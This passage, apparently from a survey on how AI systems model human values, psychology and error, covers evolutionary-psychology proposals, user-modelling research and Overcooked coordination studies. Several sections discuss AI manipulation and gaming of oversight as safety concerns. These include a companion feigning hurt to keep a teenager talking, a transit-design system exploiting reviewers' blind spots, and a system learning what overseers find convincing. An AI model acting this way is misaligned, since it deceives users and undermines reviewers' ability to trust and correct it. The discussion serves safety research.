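A later proposal gives evolution a larger role. It concerns AI systems that are already nearly aligned and want to become fully aligned, so they ask what "human values" means. Under the proposal, human values are the preferences that humans evolved to have, and the systems should look for the details in evolutionary psychology, the study of behaviour as a product of natural selection.

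Sarma and Hay use biology as a first guess that observation can correct, whereas this proposal uses biology to define what the system is trying to learn, and observation only helps to fill in the details. The definition also includes traits that Panksepp's list omits, such as a sense of fairness towards unrelated members of one's group.

Evolutionary psychology is attractive as a basis for inference because it also explains why people make mistakes. Evolved preferences suited the conditions in which people's ancestors lived and can lead people to harm themselves in new ones. A taste for sugar and fat helped people when both were scarce but now contributes to heart disease in many of them. Ana's appetite for stories may similarly have done her ancestors no harm, because their storytellers had to stop to sleep.

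But knowing that a preference is out of date does not determine whether a system should serve it. In such cases, the proposal relies on what people would want if they knew more and had thought for longer, which is close to the considered preferences the assistant was already trying to infer. The proposal also acknowledges that much of evolutionary psychology still consists of plausible stories that are easier to invent than to test.

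### Byrnes's proposal to give the machine social drives

Steven Byrnes, a researcher who studies the brain with AI safety in mind, writes about a hypothetical "brain-like AGI", an AI with general abilities like a person's that learns in roughly the way a brain does. In *Intro to brain-like AGI safety 12. Two paths forward*, he suggests working out which evolved, innate drives underlie people's social and moral intuitions, editing them, and building the edited versions into such an AI.

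An assistant built on Sarma and Hay's plan would contain a model of Ana's need for company, while one built on Byrnes's plan would have something like sympathy for her. The plans overlap somewhat, because Sarma and Hay also describe a desirable AI as mammalian values merged with machine cognition, but they mostly argue for evolved motivations as an aid to learning what people want.

Byrnes first has to explain how genes can produce a social drive. In *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2026), he divides the brain into a part that learns from scratch, which includes the cortex, and a part that genes specify, which includes the brainstem. People react strongly to insults, but each person has to learn what an insult is, so genes cannot specify in advance where in the brain that concept will end up.

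*Social drives 1* illustrates Byrnes's answer with a spider. Genes can build a crude detector for a big spider in view, but not for the belief that there is one behind the sofa. If the brain also learns to predict when the detector will fire, the prediction can set off the same alarm when the spider is out of sight. Byrnes thinks reactions to people spread in a similar way, from seeing a friend in pain to just thinking about it.

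Byrnes sorts these reactions by whether the other person is a friend or an enemy, and whether that person is thinking about you. "Sympathy Reward" makes a friend's happiness pleasant, and "Approval Reward" makes a friend's good opinion pleasant. People have the opposite reactions to enemies, enjoying their suffering and wanting to provoke them. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, Byrnes says designers can and should leave out the reactions to enemies.

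Sympathy alone would still be dangerous. A powerful machine whose only goal was for people to feel good might strap everyone to a table and supply them with heroin. In humans, the wish for approval develops into pride, honesty and respect for other people's preferences, and Byrnes hopes that a version of it would restrain the machine. In Ana's case, that wish might lead the assistant to keep its promise about midnight when another episode would please her more.

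Byrnes himself has doubts about this. People may behave well partly because they might always get caught, and that deterrent would not apply to a machine far more capable than its overseers. The machine would also lack a human body and upbringing, so the existence of decent people does not guarantee that it would be decent. In a discussion of *Social drives 2*, he adds that, as far as he knows, scientists have not yet identified the groups of neurons he proposes for telling friends from enemies.

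Even if the drives worked, an AI system would still need a model of human psychology. Byrnes points out that sympathetic people often want others to have what they themselves would like. An assistant that cared about Ana would still have to find out whether the episode or the sleep made her happier.

### How much of what people value comes from culture

A common objection is that most values come from language and upbringing. In rich countries, people satisfy hunger and thirst easily, so those drives determine few of the day's choices, and culture shapes the rest. Children learn what a good person does by listening to the people around them, and they come to feel proud or ashamed accordingly. Ana's midnight bedtime, for example, presumably owes much to office hours and health advice, and studies of rats would not have predicted it.

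The mammalian account can accommodate this because it includes cultural history. In *Integrative Biological Simulation, Neuropsychology, and AI Safety*, Sarma, Safron and Hay (2018) also offer a version with a middle layer between the drives that all mammals share and the products of deliberation and culture. This layer contains human elaborations of those drives, such as family membership, group loyalty, gift-giving and storytelling. Ana's series fits better in that layer than under SEEKING.

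Byrnes replies that culture can only shape innate drives that are already there. People have raised wolves and chimpanzees in loving homes, and the animals did not grow up with human values. This is a strong argument against expecting a machine to become kind merely because kind people bring it up, but a weaker one for building evolved drives into a model of humans. A system that only has to understand Ana might learn the results of culture directly, for instance from the many accounts people have written of their lives.

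The cultural objection limits the starting assumption but doesn't make it useless. The robot could infer from evolved motivations that people get attached to animals, but it could learn which animals the family eats only from the family's own customs. The mammalian part of the account offers very little help in deciding whether Ana should have another episode.

### Disputes over basic emotions and replication

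Emotion researchers disagree about whether emotions come in a few basic kinds. *Tackling challenges in the study of animal emotions* describes a continuing debate, in which Panksepp's list is the most prominent version of the claim that animal emotions do.

Joseph LeDoux and Richard Brown hold that a threatened rat has an active "defensive survival circuit" but no fear, because an emotion requires an abstract idea of oneself. A commentary on *The Affective Core of the Self* replies that this goes too far, given decades of evidence for similar emotional circuits in all mammals. Either way, a threatened animal has a circuit that makes it defend itself, and a system can use that fact to anticipate the behaviour without knowing what the animal feels.

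Lisa Feldman Barrett's position is a stronger challenge to this view. *Going Native. Emotion Science in the Twenty-First Century* summarises her as arguing that people construct emotions out of the language and concepts of their culture, and that feelings such as fear have no lawful connection to survival states. If she is right, a system that expects separation to cause the same grief in everyone will misread some people badly. However, Viola (2017), in *Constructing nonhuman animal emotion*, suspects that the attempt to extend her approach to animals is poorly founded.

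Edmund Rolls rejects the short list for another reason. In *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related*, he proposes classifying emotions by the particular reward or punishment involved and the actions available. A designer who agreed with him could still build in an account of what people find rewarding, but would not divide it into seven categories.

The underlying findings may also be unreliable. Sarma and colleagues call the widespread concern about reproducibility in biology and psychology a key obstacle to their approach. Their next step is a community effort to replicate the studies that matter most. They have started collecting suggestions for which studies to repeat, and they want to help experts reach a consensus by having them answer questions over several rounds.

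This response is sensible, but it is a plan for checking the foundations, not evidence that they are sound. Until then, designers can limit the damage from mistaken biological assumptions by giving them modest odds. The robot that put 99 to 1 odds on a wrong assumption recovered after eleven evenings, whereas the robot that was certain never recovered.

### Why explaining a motive does not justify it

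Even a correct account of where a motive comes from doesn't show whether anyone should act on it. In OpenAI's example of someone about to send an angry email, RAGE may explain the urge, but it isn't a reason to send the email.

Dale and Saad (2024), in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, examine whether an evolutionary explanation of a value can undermine it. They adapt a thought experiment from the philosopher Richard Joyce in which you believe that baobab trees are native to Australia, then learn that someone gave you a pill designed to make you believe it. The belief could still be true by coincidence, but you no longer have a good reason to hold it.

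The premise of evolutionary debunking arguments is that natural selection shaped people's values by favouring whatever helped their ancestors to reproduce, and had no tendency to favour moral truth. The conclusion is that those values lack justification. Some philosophers apply the argument only to particular values, such as selfishness, revenge or a preference for one's own species, while others apply it to the whole of morality.

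Dale and Saad say that the status of these arguments is extremely controversial, but that they matter for AI even if they are unsound. A capable system might find one convincing and change its values, whatever its designers intended. A system that had learned to see its values as products of evolution would already accept the arguments' first premise.

The three proposals differ in how vulnerable they are to debunking arguments. Sarma and Hay's is the least vulnerable, because it uses evolved motivations to describe what people want and expects moral philosophy to contribute as well. A proposal that defines human values as evolved preferences is more vulnerable, since a successful debunking argument would discredit the whole definition. Byrnes discards the reactions to enemies, so he evidently judges human drives by a standard other than their origin, and the safety of his machine depends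 on that standard.

How much this matters depends on what the system can do. Dale and Saad suggest that there may be nothing wrong with a personal assistant that just follows its owner's preferences if it can significantly affect only her, but that a system able to shape humanity's future should not depend on one person's whims. Ana's assistant has no reason to overrule her because of the evolutionary origins of her love of stories.

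### What attachment research could tell the designers of AI companions

AI companions, chatbots that people use as friends or partners, are a more promising use for this knowledge than Ana's television, because they work by engaging people's need for attachment. Many young people already use them.

Suppose that Ana's niece Mia, who is sixteen, talks to a companion for two hours every evening and often opens it again minutes after saying goodnight. In the company's records, her long sessions and quick returns look like signs of a well-liked product. Someone who knew about separation distress would also consider that the companion might be relieving Mia's loneliness each evening without addressing its cause, as the morphine soothed Panksepp's puppies without giving them any company. The usage data might look the same if she simply enjoyed the conversations.

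A designer who had thought of this would collect different evidence. She could ask users how they feel the next morning and whether they are seeing more or less of their friends, and look closely at goodbyes, outages and updates that change the companion's personality. She could also foresee that withdrawing a companion might cause real grief. The company could learn this from usage data only after withdrawing the companion, and might not learn it even then, because a grieving user who has left produces no more data.

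Byrnes thinks that the innate detectors for other people respond to faces, speech sounds and soft touch, among other things. If so, giving a text-based companion a voice might strengthen users' attachment more than one would predict from their previous behaviour. *Social drives 1* also treats concern for the welfare of teddy bears, and Blake Lemoine's attempt to help Google's chatbot LaMDA, as sympathy that has misfired.

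The same essay observes that people who care about someone's feelings can be manipulated by anyone who can display the right feelings. A companion that seemed hurt whenever Mia said goodnight could use her sympathy to keep her talking. If the company compared several farewells and kept whichever led to the longest sessions, it might well choose the hurt one. A designer who understood why it worked could rule it out before the test.

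Attachment research can suggest what may be happening to Mia but cannot confirm it. If she grows lonelier as she uses the companion more, she may be turning to it because she is lonely, or it may be making her lonelier. Human bonds are also more varied and flexible than those of the rodents in many attachment experiments, so it is risky to assume that a teenager will respond to a chatbot as a young animal responds to its mother.

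The designer therefore needs both kinds of knowledge, one to suggest explanations and the other to find out which fits a particular user. This does not require her to write seven emotional systems into the companion's code. She can read about attachment in a textbook, and the language model behind the companion was probably trained on the same textbook.

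## The view that training on human data supplies the model

Supporters of the third view expect a system trained on enough human data to acquire a usable model of people, including their typical mistakes, just by learning to predict what they write and do. If the language model behind Mia's companion has already learned from the textbook on attachment, for example, perhaps nobody needs to program that psychology in.

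### Why predicting text rewards a model of people

A language model begins as a base model, which developers train to continue text. At each point in a huge collection of documents, the model gives a probability to every possible next word (strictly, to words and parts of words). Training adjusts the model to reduce a penalty:

penalty = −ln P(the word that actually came next)

Suppose a forum post reads, "I swore I'd be asleep by midnight, then I watched three more episodes, and this morning I feel", and the next word is "stupid". A model that doesn't use the broken plan might give "stupid" a probability of 2%, for a penalty of 3.9, while one that connects broken plans with regret might give it 40%, for a penalty of 0.9. These numbers are invented, but similar reductions in penalty recur across billions of sentences, and they favour a model that represents what writers and characters believe,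 want and tend to get wrong.

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) illustrates the argument with a story that a base model helped to write. Linda asks her former colleague David to recommend her for a job, unaware that he wants it himself, and he gives her a lukewarm reference. To continue such a story plausibly, a model has to keep what Linda knows separate from what David wants.

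*Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022) demonstrates this mechanism in an earlier, small-scale experiment. Andreas invented an encyclopedia with three kinds of author. The first kind believed one set of statements, the second believed a different set, and the third believed both, including the contradictions. He trained a small network to predict the text of 10,000 articles without any information about who had written them. A simple classifier could still identify the kind of author with 98% accuracy from the network's internal state halfway through an unfamiliar article. When Andreas set that state to the average for the first kind of author, 89% of the network's output was consistent with that author's beliefs. The network had learned to represent authors because an author's beliefs help to predict the next statement.

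Andreas claims only that language models represent people in a narrow sense. A model can represent a writer's beliefs without having beliefs of its own, and models in 2022 often lost track of those beliefs within a paragraph.

An assistant built on a good language model could help Ana without a formula for present bias. Its training data would include many accounts by people who meant to go to sleep but kept watching. These accounts would describe what set off the lapse, how they felt the next day and what they tried afterwards. The assistant might suggest that she stop halfway through an episode, before the cliffhanger, and might predict that she would mind a reminder less than a refusal. A model that learns from examples can also pick up the typical size of people's errors, which psychology seldom supplies.

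An AI system can also learn evolutionary psychology from human data. Marks and colleagues quote an answer from Claude Sonnet 4.5 that gives the evolutionary explanation for why humans crave sugar. Nobody had to build a drive for sweetness into the model for it to produce this answer.

### Networks that learned from choices between gambles

Before language models were this capable, researchers had tried replacing theories with data on a much simpler kind of behaviour. For *Using large-scale experiments and machine learning to discover theories of human decision-making* (2021), Peterson, Bourgin and colleagues paid people online to choose between two gambles with stated payoffs and probabilities. They collected data on about 13,000 pairs of gambles and analysed 9,831, more than thirty times as many as in the largest earlier dataset. They trained neural networks under progressively looser psychological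 constraints and measured how often each network predicted the majority's choice.

| What the network could learn | Majority choices predicted |
|---|---|
| How much each payoff is worth to people | 81.4% |
| The same, and how heavily people weigh each probability | 82.3% |
| Any pattern at all, including effects of one gamble on the other | 84.8% |

The second row has the structure of prospect theory, the best-known psychological account of risky choice. How much people value a gamble depends on which gamble it is compared with. Such theories exclude this pattern, which largely accounts for the improvement in the third row. None of 21 other published theories predicted the choices better than prospect theory.

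Peterson and colleagues then built a simpler model that switches between two ways of valuing payoffs and two ways of weighing probabilities, depending on both gambles. It predicted 84.2% of majority choices, almost as many as the unconstrained network. One of its two ways of valuing payoffs turned out to be loss aversion, the already known tendency to give losses more weight than gains.

However, the theories written by people usually did better when the networks had only as much data as earlier experiments had provided. The networks overtook them only as the data grew, and what the networks learned was partly specific to the people whose choices they were trained on. In *Modelling dataset bias in machine-learned theories of economic decision-making*, Thomas, Straub and colleagues (2024) tested a network trained on the online choices against choices made in a laboratory, and its error rose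 by about half. The online participants had chosen closer to fifty-fifty even when one gamble was plainly better, probably because more of them were guessing. A network trained on their choices therefore learns some of this guessing as if it were how people choose in general.

Researchers have since extended the approach. *Capturing the complexity of human strategic decision making* (2025) reports that a network trained on more than 90,000 decisions in two-player games predicted people's choices better than the leading theories of strategic behaviour. *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (2025) applies similar training to a language model, Centaur, using data from 160 psychology experiments.

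Written psychology is still useful, however. *Predicting human decisions with behavioral theories and machine learning* (Plonsky, Apel and colleagues, 2019) describes a competition to predict choices between gambles from a fairly small dataset. The one entry that used no behavioural theory came 16th out of 20. The winner fed the predictions of a psychological model called BEAST into a machine-learning algorithm. In the published version, Plonsky, Apel and colleagues (2025) found that this hybrid also predicted more accurately than neural networks trained on extensive data. That result counts against the strongest form of the third view, at least for gambles. Psychologists have had decades to refine their theories of how people choose between gambles, and nobody has a comparable theory of, for example, when people stop watching television.

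### Learning people's biases together with their rewards

A network can predict choices between gambles without establishing what anyone wants. In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (2019), Shah, Gundotra and colleagues attempted the harder task of learning from data how a person plans, including her biases, and using that to infer her reward function.

Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem shows that a system can't infer both how a person plans and what she wants from her behaviour alone, without further assumptions. Shah and colleagues assumed that a person plans in the same way across similar tasks, and added one of two other assumptions. In one version, the system was told what the person wanted in some of the tasks, so it could learn how she planned in those and use that to infer what she wanted in the rest. In the other, they assumed that she planned nearly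 perfectly. The system started with a network trained to imitate a perfect planner, then adjusted the planner and the rewards together until they fitted her behaviour.

The "people" were twelve computer programs with different biases, moving through small mazes in which a few squares had rewards or penalties. One program resembled Ana. It set out for a large reward but stayed at a smaller one on the way, because its plan didn't account for how its preference would change when it got close to the smaller reward. The table gives the share of the available reward that a system could earn by acting on the rewards it had inferred. The last column shows how often the system correctly predicted the moves of the program resembling Ana in new mazes.

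| How the system modelled the planner | Reward earned, average of 12 programs | Reward earned, tempted program | Tempted program's moves predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assumed it was perfect | 67% | 86% | 60% |
| Assumed noisy rationality | 80% | 74% | 59% |
| Learned it from tasks with known rewards | 90% | 91% | 59% |
| Learned it, starting from a perfect planner | 86% | 88% | 62% |
| Learned it, with no such starting point | 3% | 3% | 71% |

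On average, learning the planner with one of the further assumptions did better than both fixed assumptions. But a neural network only approximates planning, and this lost some of the reward. When the program planned perfectly, a system with an exact model of perfect planning earned 98% of the reward, while the learned planners earned about 87%. Shah and colleagues concluded that this loss outweighed the benefit of learning, and recommended a middle ground between learning from data and using known biases. Networks have improved greatly since 2019, so the loss is probably smaller now.

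Better networks would not fix the failure in the last row. The system in that row predicted the tempted program's moves better than any other system did, yet the rewards it inferred were almost useless for identifying the program's goals.

### How systems of 2026 build a picture of the user

Recent systems start with a language model that already contains much general knowledge about people. They need a way to apply that knowledge to a particular person.

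Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Latticing*, try to infer why people do things, and cite the inversion problem as their reason. Their system takes in chat logs, or screenshots captured as someone types and clicks. A language model turns this material into short factual observations. Another model then looks for observations that recur or conflict, and proposes motives that would explain them. One observation can support several motives. The system then repeats this step on the motives proposed for different days, to separate lasting motives from passing ones. If Ana's assistant worked this way, it could connect her request at six, her fourth episode and her complaint the next morning about being tired.

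Nine people let the system observe their computers for at least four days. They then rated its statements about them, and those of a leading system that mostly records facts, on a scale from −3 to 3. They rated the new system's statements higher for revealing something important about who they were (1.17 against −0.37) and slightly lower for accuracy (1.30 against 1.72), though the difference in accuracy could be due to chance. The system wrote that one participant's use of productivity tools signalled an intention to work but mostly came after tasks had piled up, which is similar to Ana's problem.

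In a second test, twelve other people rated actions that an assistant proposed to take for them. Actions based on the inferred motives met their underlying needs better than actions based only on the task (4.60 against 3.84 out of 7) and were just as useful in the short run. These results are encouraging, but the groups were small, and the ratings measure whether people recognise themselves in a description. People can find a good story about themselves convincing even if it is untrue. One participant, whom the system had observed only during her spring break, thought several statements described her as she was on holiday.

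UserHarness addresses a narrower problem, tracking what a person has seen and therefore believes. Suppose an email arrives at 11 p.m. cancelling Ana's early meeting, and her assistant has read it but she hasn't. If she goes to bed at midnight, it may be only because she thinks she has to get up early. An assistant that confused its own knowledge with hers might conclude that she has more self-control than before.

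The method, which Qian, Liu and Ji (2026), in *UserHarness*, developed, takes a story, a question about one of its characters and a set of possible answers. For each character it reconstructs a repeating sequence:

state of the world → what she observes → what she believes → what she does → new state of the world

A character's beliefs change only when she sees or hears something relevant, and her actions follow from her goal and her beliefs, even when those beliefs are false. The system rejects any answer that requires her to know something she could not have known.

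On five sets of test stories, GPT-5.4 averaged 73% when it answered directly and 96% with UserHarness, but the researchers supplied the rules about who can observe what. A version that used hand-written rules and no language model averaged 76%. It answered every question correctly in one set but only 7% in another, where interpreting the stories required a language model. The researchers had refined these rules on the test questions, though without seeing the answers. So the best performance came from combining learned knowledge with a little written psychology. Even then, the system had more trouble with beliefs about other people's beliefs, future actions and social goals. The test stories also had a narrator who listed the relevant events, which Ana's evenings do not.

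Ordinary conversations make poor training data for this kind of understanding, because they rarely record what the user was thinking. *Mind2Dialogue* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) uses simulated users instead. A language model gives each of 289 fictional people a reason to seek help, keeps a changing record of their goals, values, mood and trust in the assistant, and writes their messages from that record. A second participant, the "Oracle", reads the record and takes it into account when replying. For example, a simulated user called Ana might ask for another episode while her record shows that she is dreading the morning, and the Oracle could gently bring up the morning in its reply. *Mind2Dialogue* then trains an ordinary model on the conversations and the Oracle's replies but withholds the record, so the model has to learn to give well-informed replies from the words alone.

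Wang and colleagues trained three fairly small open models on about 8,200 examples. The models improved by 27 to 41 percentage points on a test of whether replies respect preferences the user expressed earlier. Qwen, for example, rose from 23% to 57%. GPT-5-mini scored 91% without this training, so a system may not need simulated minds to acquire the skill. Two of the models also got better at answering questions about what story characters believe and will do. The third, OLMo, got worse on two of the three tests of these questions, although it followed preferences better.

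A language model filled in the simulated mental states, so they aren't measurements of anyone's mind. If that model gives its imaginary procrastinators more guilt than real ones feel, a system trained on them will tend to predict that Ana feels guilty.

### Whether a good predictor can tell which acts are mistakes

The main objection to this view is Christiano's point that a model could predict Ana's behaviour perfectly without distinguishing her mistakes from her choices. The best predictor in the maze experiment did not distinguish mistakes from choices.

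But that predictor learned only from moves through a maze, and human data contain more than what people did. People also write about their regrets, apologise, make resolutions, warn their friends and make fun of their own excuses. A model that predicts all this has to learn which acts people consider mistakes, and in what circumstances. Andreas gives an example from a 2022 language model, which was given a story in which Pat, who has never seen the demonstration, watches someone drop a bowling ball and a leaf in a vacuum chamber. The model continued the story by having Pat predict that the ball would land first, then added that Pat was wrong and explained why. It had represented both a typical error and the standard that makes it an error.

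This is a good reply, but it does not refute the theorem. It adds the assumption that what people on reflection call a mistake usually is one. Text is full of the shared assumptions that Armstrong and Mindermann thought people must have. A system can absorb these without anyone listing them, which is a large advantage over a theory written by hand.

Ana's case is less clear than Pat's, however, because physics shows where Pat went wrong, whereas people disagree about late nights. A sleep doctor calls the fourth episode a mistake, and a friend replies that life is short. A base model can continue either text, and as Andreas points out, a model trained on people who disagree has no single belief of its own. What the model says about late nights then depends partly on post-training, which turns the base model into an assistant by rewarding some answers over others. In deciding which answers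 to reward, developers are choosing among theories of human error. Regret is probably overrepresented in the training data too, since someone who stayed up late and enjoyed it has little reason to post about it the next day.

A system got this wrong with one of Zhao and colleagues' participants. It detected that the time he spent cooking with friends competed with his research, and presented this as a problem. He briefly wondered whether his life was in disarray because he cooked too much, then decided that the two did compete but that the cooking was not a mistake. Ana's assistant could easily misjudge the hour she spends watching television with her husband in the same way, and it would find out most quickly by asking her.

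## The view that AI systems should model people as little as possible

An AI system that has learned where people go wrong can use that knowledge to help them or to mislead them. In 2019, Kumar and Garrabrant therefore called for more research on systems that work without human models. They were writing about AI with general abilities like a person's, and by human models they meant models of how people evaluate things, such as what they approve of or what looks good to them, rather than what they would want on reflection.

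### The transit system and the independent audit

The main example is an AI system that designs a mass transit network for a new city. Its developers aren't sure it is safe, so they first run it in isolation on data about invented cities, some of them outlandish. The designs look sensible, and the system supports them with arguments and measurements. The developers must then decide whether to let it plan the real network.

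Kumar and Garrabrant think how reliable human review is depends heavily on whether the system models the people checking its work. Good transport networks usually look good to reviewers, but so do some bad ones. Reviewers might admire a simple map and a grand central station, for example, and not notice that the last bus leaves the hospital ten minutes before the night shift ends. A system that knows only about transport may make such mistakes, but it can't favour the ones that are easy to miss. If it also knows what reviewers overlook, its designs can end up with exactly those flaws, because they don't reduce reviewers' approval.

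An example with invented numbers shows how much this matters. In it, half of the designs each system proposes are good, and the reviewers approve 90% of the good ones.

| System | Bad designs that reviewers approve | Chance that an approved design is good |
|---|---|---|
| Has no model of the reviewers | 10% | 90% |
| Has learned what reviewers like | 80% | 53% |

Approval raises the chance that a design is good from 50% to 90% with the first system, but only to 53% with the second. Kumar and Garrabrant describe this as losing an independent audit. They compare it to an exam, which is a fair measure of what students know if they studied the subject but a worse one if they studied past papers.

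However, the second system may have an advantage, because knowing about people helps it work out what passengers need. If 90% of its designs were good before review, 91% of the approved ones would be good, slightly more than for the first system. But the developers' confidence would then rest almost entirely on the system rather than on the review. If they were wrong about the 90%, the review would be unlikely to reveal it.

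Leaving out the human model doesn't make the audit fully independent. When developers reject a flawed design, repair the system and try again, they gradually select for versions whose flaws they fail to notice. Kumar and Garrabrant expect this effect to be weaker, because it operates only when developers revise the system, not throughout the system's search for a design.

### Bugs, threats and two more speculative worries

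Ordinary programming errors are another reason for caution. Developers might intend to give a powerful system a limited task but accidentally build one that pursues a goal without limit. If the goal is solving puzzles, the system might be disastrous for anyone in its way. But if the goal refers to what people want, and a programmer has typed a minus sign instead of a plus, the system will try to bring about whatever people most want to avoid.

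OpenAI had a small accident of this kind in 2019. It was training a language model on human ratings when a change to the code reversed the sign of the reward. OpenAI had told its raters to give sexually explicit text very low scores, so the model learned to write nothing else, in fluent English. The researchers were asleep and noticed only when the training had finished. Critics of Kumar and Garrabrant doubt that anyone would give a powerful system a fixed goal that nobody could correct afterwards, and OpenAI was able to correct its code. But the accident shows that a reversed sign can produce something much worse than nonsense when the reward comes from people.

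A system that knows what people value and acts to protect it can be blackmailed. Someone could extort money from a user's AI assistant by threatening to delete the user's family photographs. The same threat would not work on a television, which doesn't know what its owner values. One critic answers that anyone who cares about anything can be threatened in this way. An assistant that ignored every threat to what its user values would not serve that user very well.

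Two further worries apply only if a human model is detailed enough to resemble a person. A simulated person might be able to suffer, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls the mistreatment of such beings "mind crime". Because people pursue goals, a system that predicts them might also develop a part that pursues its own goals. Kumar and Garrabrant themselves think human modelling adds only a little to this last risk.

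### Whether a useful system can avoid knowing about people

Kumar and Garrabrant concede that it is hard to see how to make such a system useful. People would have to state what they want as tasks that don't refer to people, and explicit statements tend to leave out things that matter. Even the transit problem is about passengers. A set of puzzles carries some information about whoever wrote it, and for some jobs the best method may be to copy how people think.

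Their critics consider this difficulty close to fatal. To do what people want, a system has to choose one course of action from very many. Each yes-or-no fact about what people want can at best halve the number that remain, so it takes about twenty such facts to reduce a million possibilities to one. A system that holds enough of these facts and interprets them correctly has a human model, whether or not anyone set out to build one. Kumar and Garrabrant list several kinds of safety research that do not need human models, such as limiting a system's side effects or confining it to an isolated computer. The critics argue that these methods can work without human models only because they aim to prevent harm, and that something else has to make the system useful.

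A television with a sleep timer serves Ana without modelling her at all. At six she sets it to switch off at midnight. She can check the setting in seconds, and the timer cannot persuade her to do anything. But it will also cut off a film ten minutes before the end on a night when her morning meeting has been cancelled and she could stay up. The timer works as well as it does because Ana understands her own psychology. She knows that at midnight she will want another episode and should not watch it. People can use this kind of knowledge to set up simple tasks, but nobody could specify a transit network this way.

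AI systems also learn about people from human oversight. If engineers judge only a system's results, such as whether a bridge design holds up in a simulation, the system learns mostly about bridges. Many safety researchers would like people to judge its reasoning as well, because a system can reach good results by bad methods. But the system would learn from those judgements what its overseers find convincing. Developers who want to prevent a system from learning about people would therefore have to give up some supervision, and the system might develop ways of reasoning that nobody understands.

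Supporters have since put more weight on a different argument. Researchers may eventually be able to look inside a system and tell whether it is reasoning about physics or about people, but it would be much harder to tell whether its reasoning about people was honest or manipulative, since both draw on the same knowledge. If so, a system confined to science and engineering would be easier to supervise, because any reasoning about people would be a warning sign.

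This seems to be the best argument for the view, and even critics agree that developers should favour uses like engineering over uses like marketing. But they doubt that companies would give up the most useful systems for this reason. They also point out that a sufficiently capable system might start learning about people by itself, for instance to get resources that people control.

### Cooking with strangers in Overcooked

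Researchers have tested the narrower question of whether a system needs data from people to work well with them. Most of these tests use a simplified version of the video game Overcooked, in which two cooks share a kitchen and a score. The cooks try to deliver as many soups as they can before the game ends. For each soup, they put three ingredients in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, put it in a dish and deliver it.

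In *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019) distinguished competition from cooperation. Programs had beaten champions at Go after practising against copies of themselves, without needing any knowledge of how people play, because an opponent's mistakes only help the program. When the two players are cooperating, a partner's mistakes hurt both of them, especially if neither expected the mistakes. A program that has practised only with itself acts as if its partner will play the same way it does. In a ring-shaped kitchen, for example, such programs usually would go round in only one direction, and kept bumping into people until the people gave way.

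Carroll and colleagues recorded about 16 games between pairs of people in each of five kitchens, trained a simple network to imitate the players, and then trained another program to cooperate with the imitation. When 60 people played with the various programs, the one that had practised with the imitation scored higher than its rivals in three kitchens and about as well as the best of them in the other two. This comparison left out 41 games, mainly because many people had been testing the program or getting in its way instead of cooking. With those games included, the program that had practised with the imitation still scored higher than the one that had practised with itself, but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.06). The benefit of the human model was therefore less clear when people behaved in ways that its training data did not cover.

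The result had another possible explanation. The imitation played more erratically than a trained program, so its partner may have learned to cope with variety, and the imitation's resemblance to a person may not have mattered. Carroll and colleagues thought this unlikely, but they suggested testing it by training one program in many different kitchens, so that it couldn't rely on habits that work in only one.

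Two years later, *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data* (Strouse, McKee and colleagues, 2021) introduced Fictitious Co-Play, a method that uses varied training partners instead of human data. The DeepMind team trained 32 programs separately, each with copies of itself. Because the programs started from different random settings, they could develop different habits, such as circling a kitchen clockwise or anticlockwise. The team saved each program at three stages: untrained, half-trained and fully trained. They then trained a new program to cooperate with all 96 saved versions, which no longer learned, so the new program had to adapt to them.

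In games with 114 people, the program that had practised with partners at different stages of training helped to deliver more soups than one that had practised with an imitation of human players. People also preferred it, though the margin was only just significant. Its half-trained and untrained practice partners were essential. The next table gives the average number of soups delivered per game with three kinds of artificial test partner.

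| Test partner | Practised with partners at all three stages | Practised only with fully trained partners |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation of human players | 10.6 | 4.7 |
| Varied programs | 11.2 | 6.9 |
| Untrained program | 8.6 | 1.0 |

People playing Overcooked spend much of their time standing still. An untrained program also dithers in the middle of the kitchen, though it is hardly a theory of human error. Programs that had practised only with experts had never had to work around a partner who stood still.

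This result is weaker evidence against human models than it seems. Strouse and colleagues had recorded only five games between people in each kitchen and used half of that data to train the model that imitated people, so their method beat a rather poor human model. Their method also requires a known, fixed reward function. Everyone in the kitchen wants to deliver soup, so a partner has to predict what people will do without having to infer their goals.

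*Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) gives an example of what happens when that assumption fails. A player who dislikes onions starts making tomato soup. A partner trained by Fictitious Co-Play ignores this and adds onions, and the mixed soup is worth nothing. Its practice partners differed in skill and habits but all pursued the same score. Ana's evenings have no agreed score, so practising with thousands of artificial viewers who all wanted more television would not help her assistant.

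Later studies have supported both sides. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) trained a program with partners whose habits were deliberately different. In the ring-shaped kitchen, 25 people scored higher on average with this program than people did with an expert human partner. In *Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents*, Liang, Chen and colleagues (2024) directly compared training data from people with training data from programs. They found that data from people worked better, especially in a more complicated kitchen. They also trained a model to generate new practice partners by blending the strategies in its data, which improved the results with both kinds of data.

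In *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination*, Jha, Carvalho and colleagues (2025) carried out the test that Carroll and colleagues had suggested. They had a program practise only with itself, but in a vast range of randomly generated kitchens. It scored higher with real people than programs that had practised with varied partners in a single kitchen, and people rated it a better partner than any alternative. So the explanation that Carroll and colleagues had thought unlikely was at least partly right.

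The most recent of these programs combines varied partners with varied kitchens. In *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (Zhang, Liang and colleagues, 2026), 73 people played with six programs, and this program scored highest although it had never trained on data from people. None of the other five had trained with an imitation of people, so the study does not overturn the 2024 finding in favour of human data.

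Zhang and colleagues also looked at what their program had learned. Its training included predicting the next state of the kitchen, which depends partly on what its partner does, and it cooperated less well without this task. It predicted people's movements better than chance, and its internal state contained an estimate of its partner's skill that loosely matched how much Overcooked experience people said they had. With artificial partners, it acted on this estimate. In one situation, if its partner was skilled, it dropped its onion in the nearest pot and relied on the partner to help fill it. If the partner was a beginner, it went to a fuller pot to make sure at least one soup got cooked.

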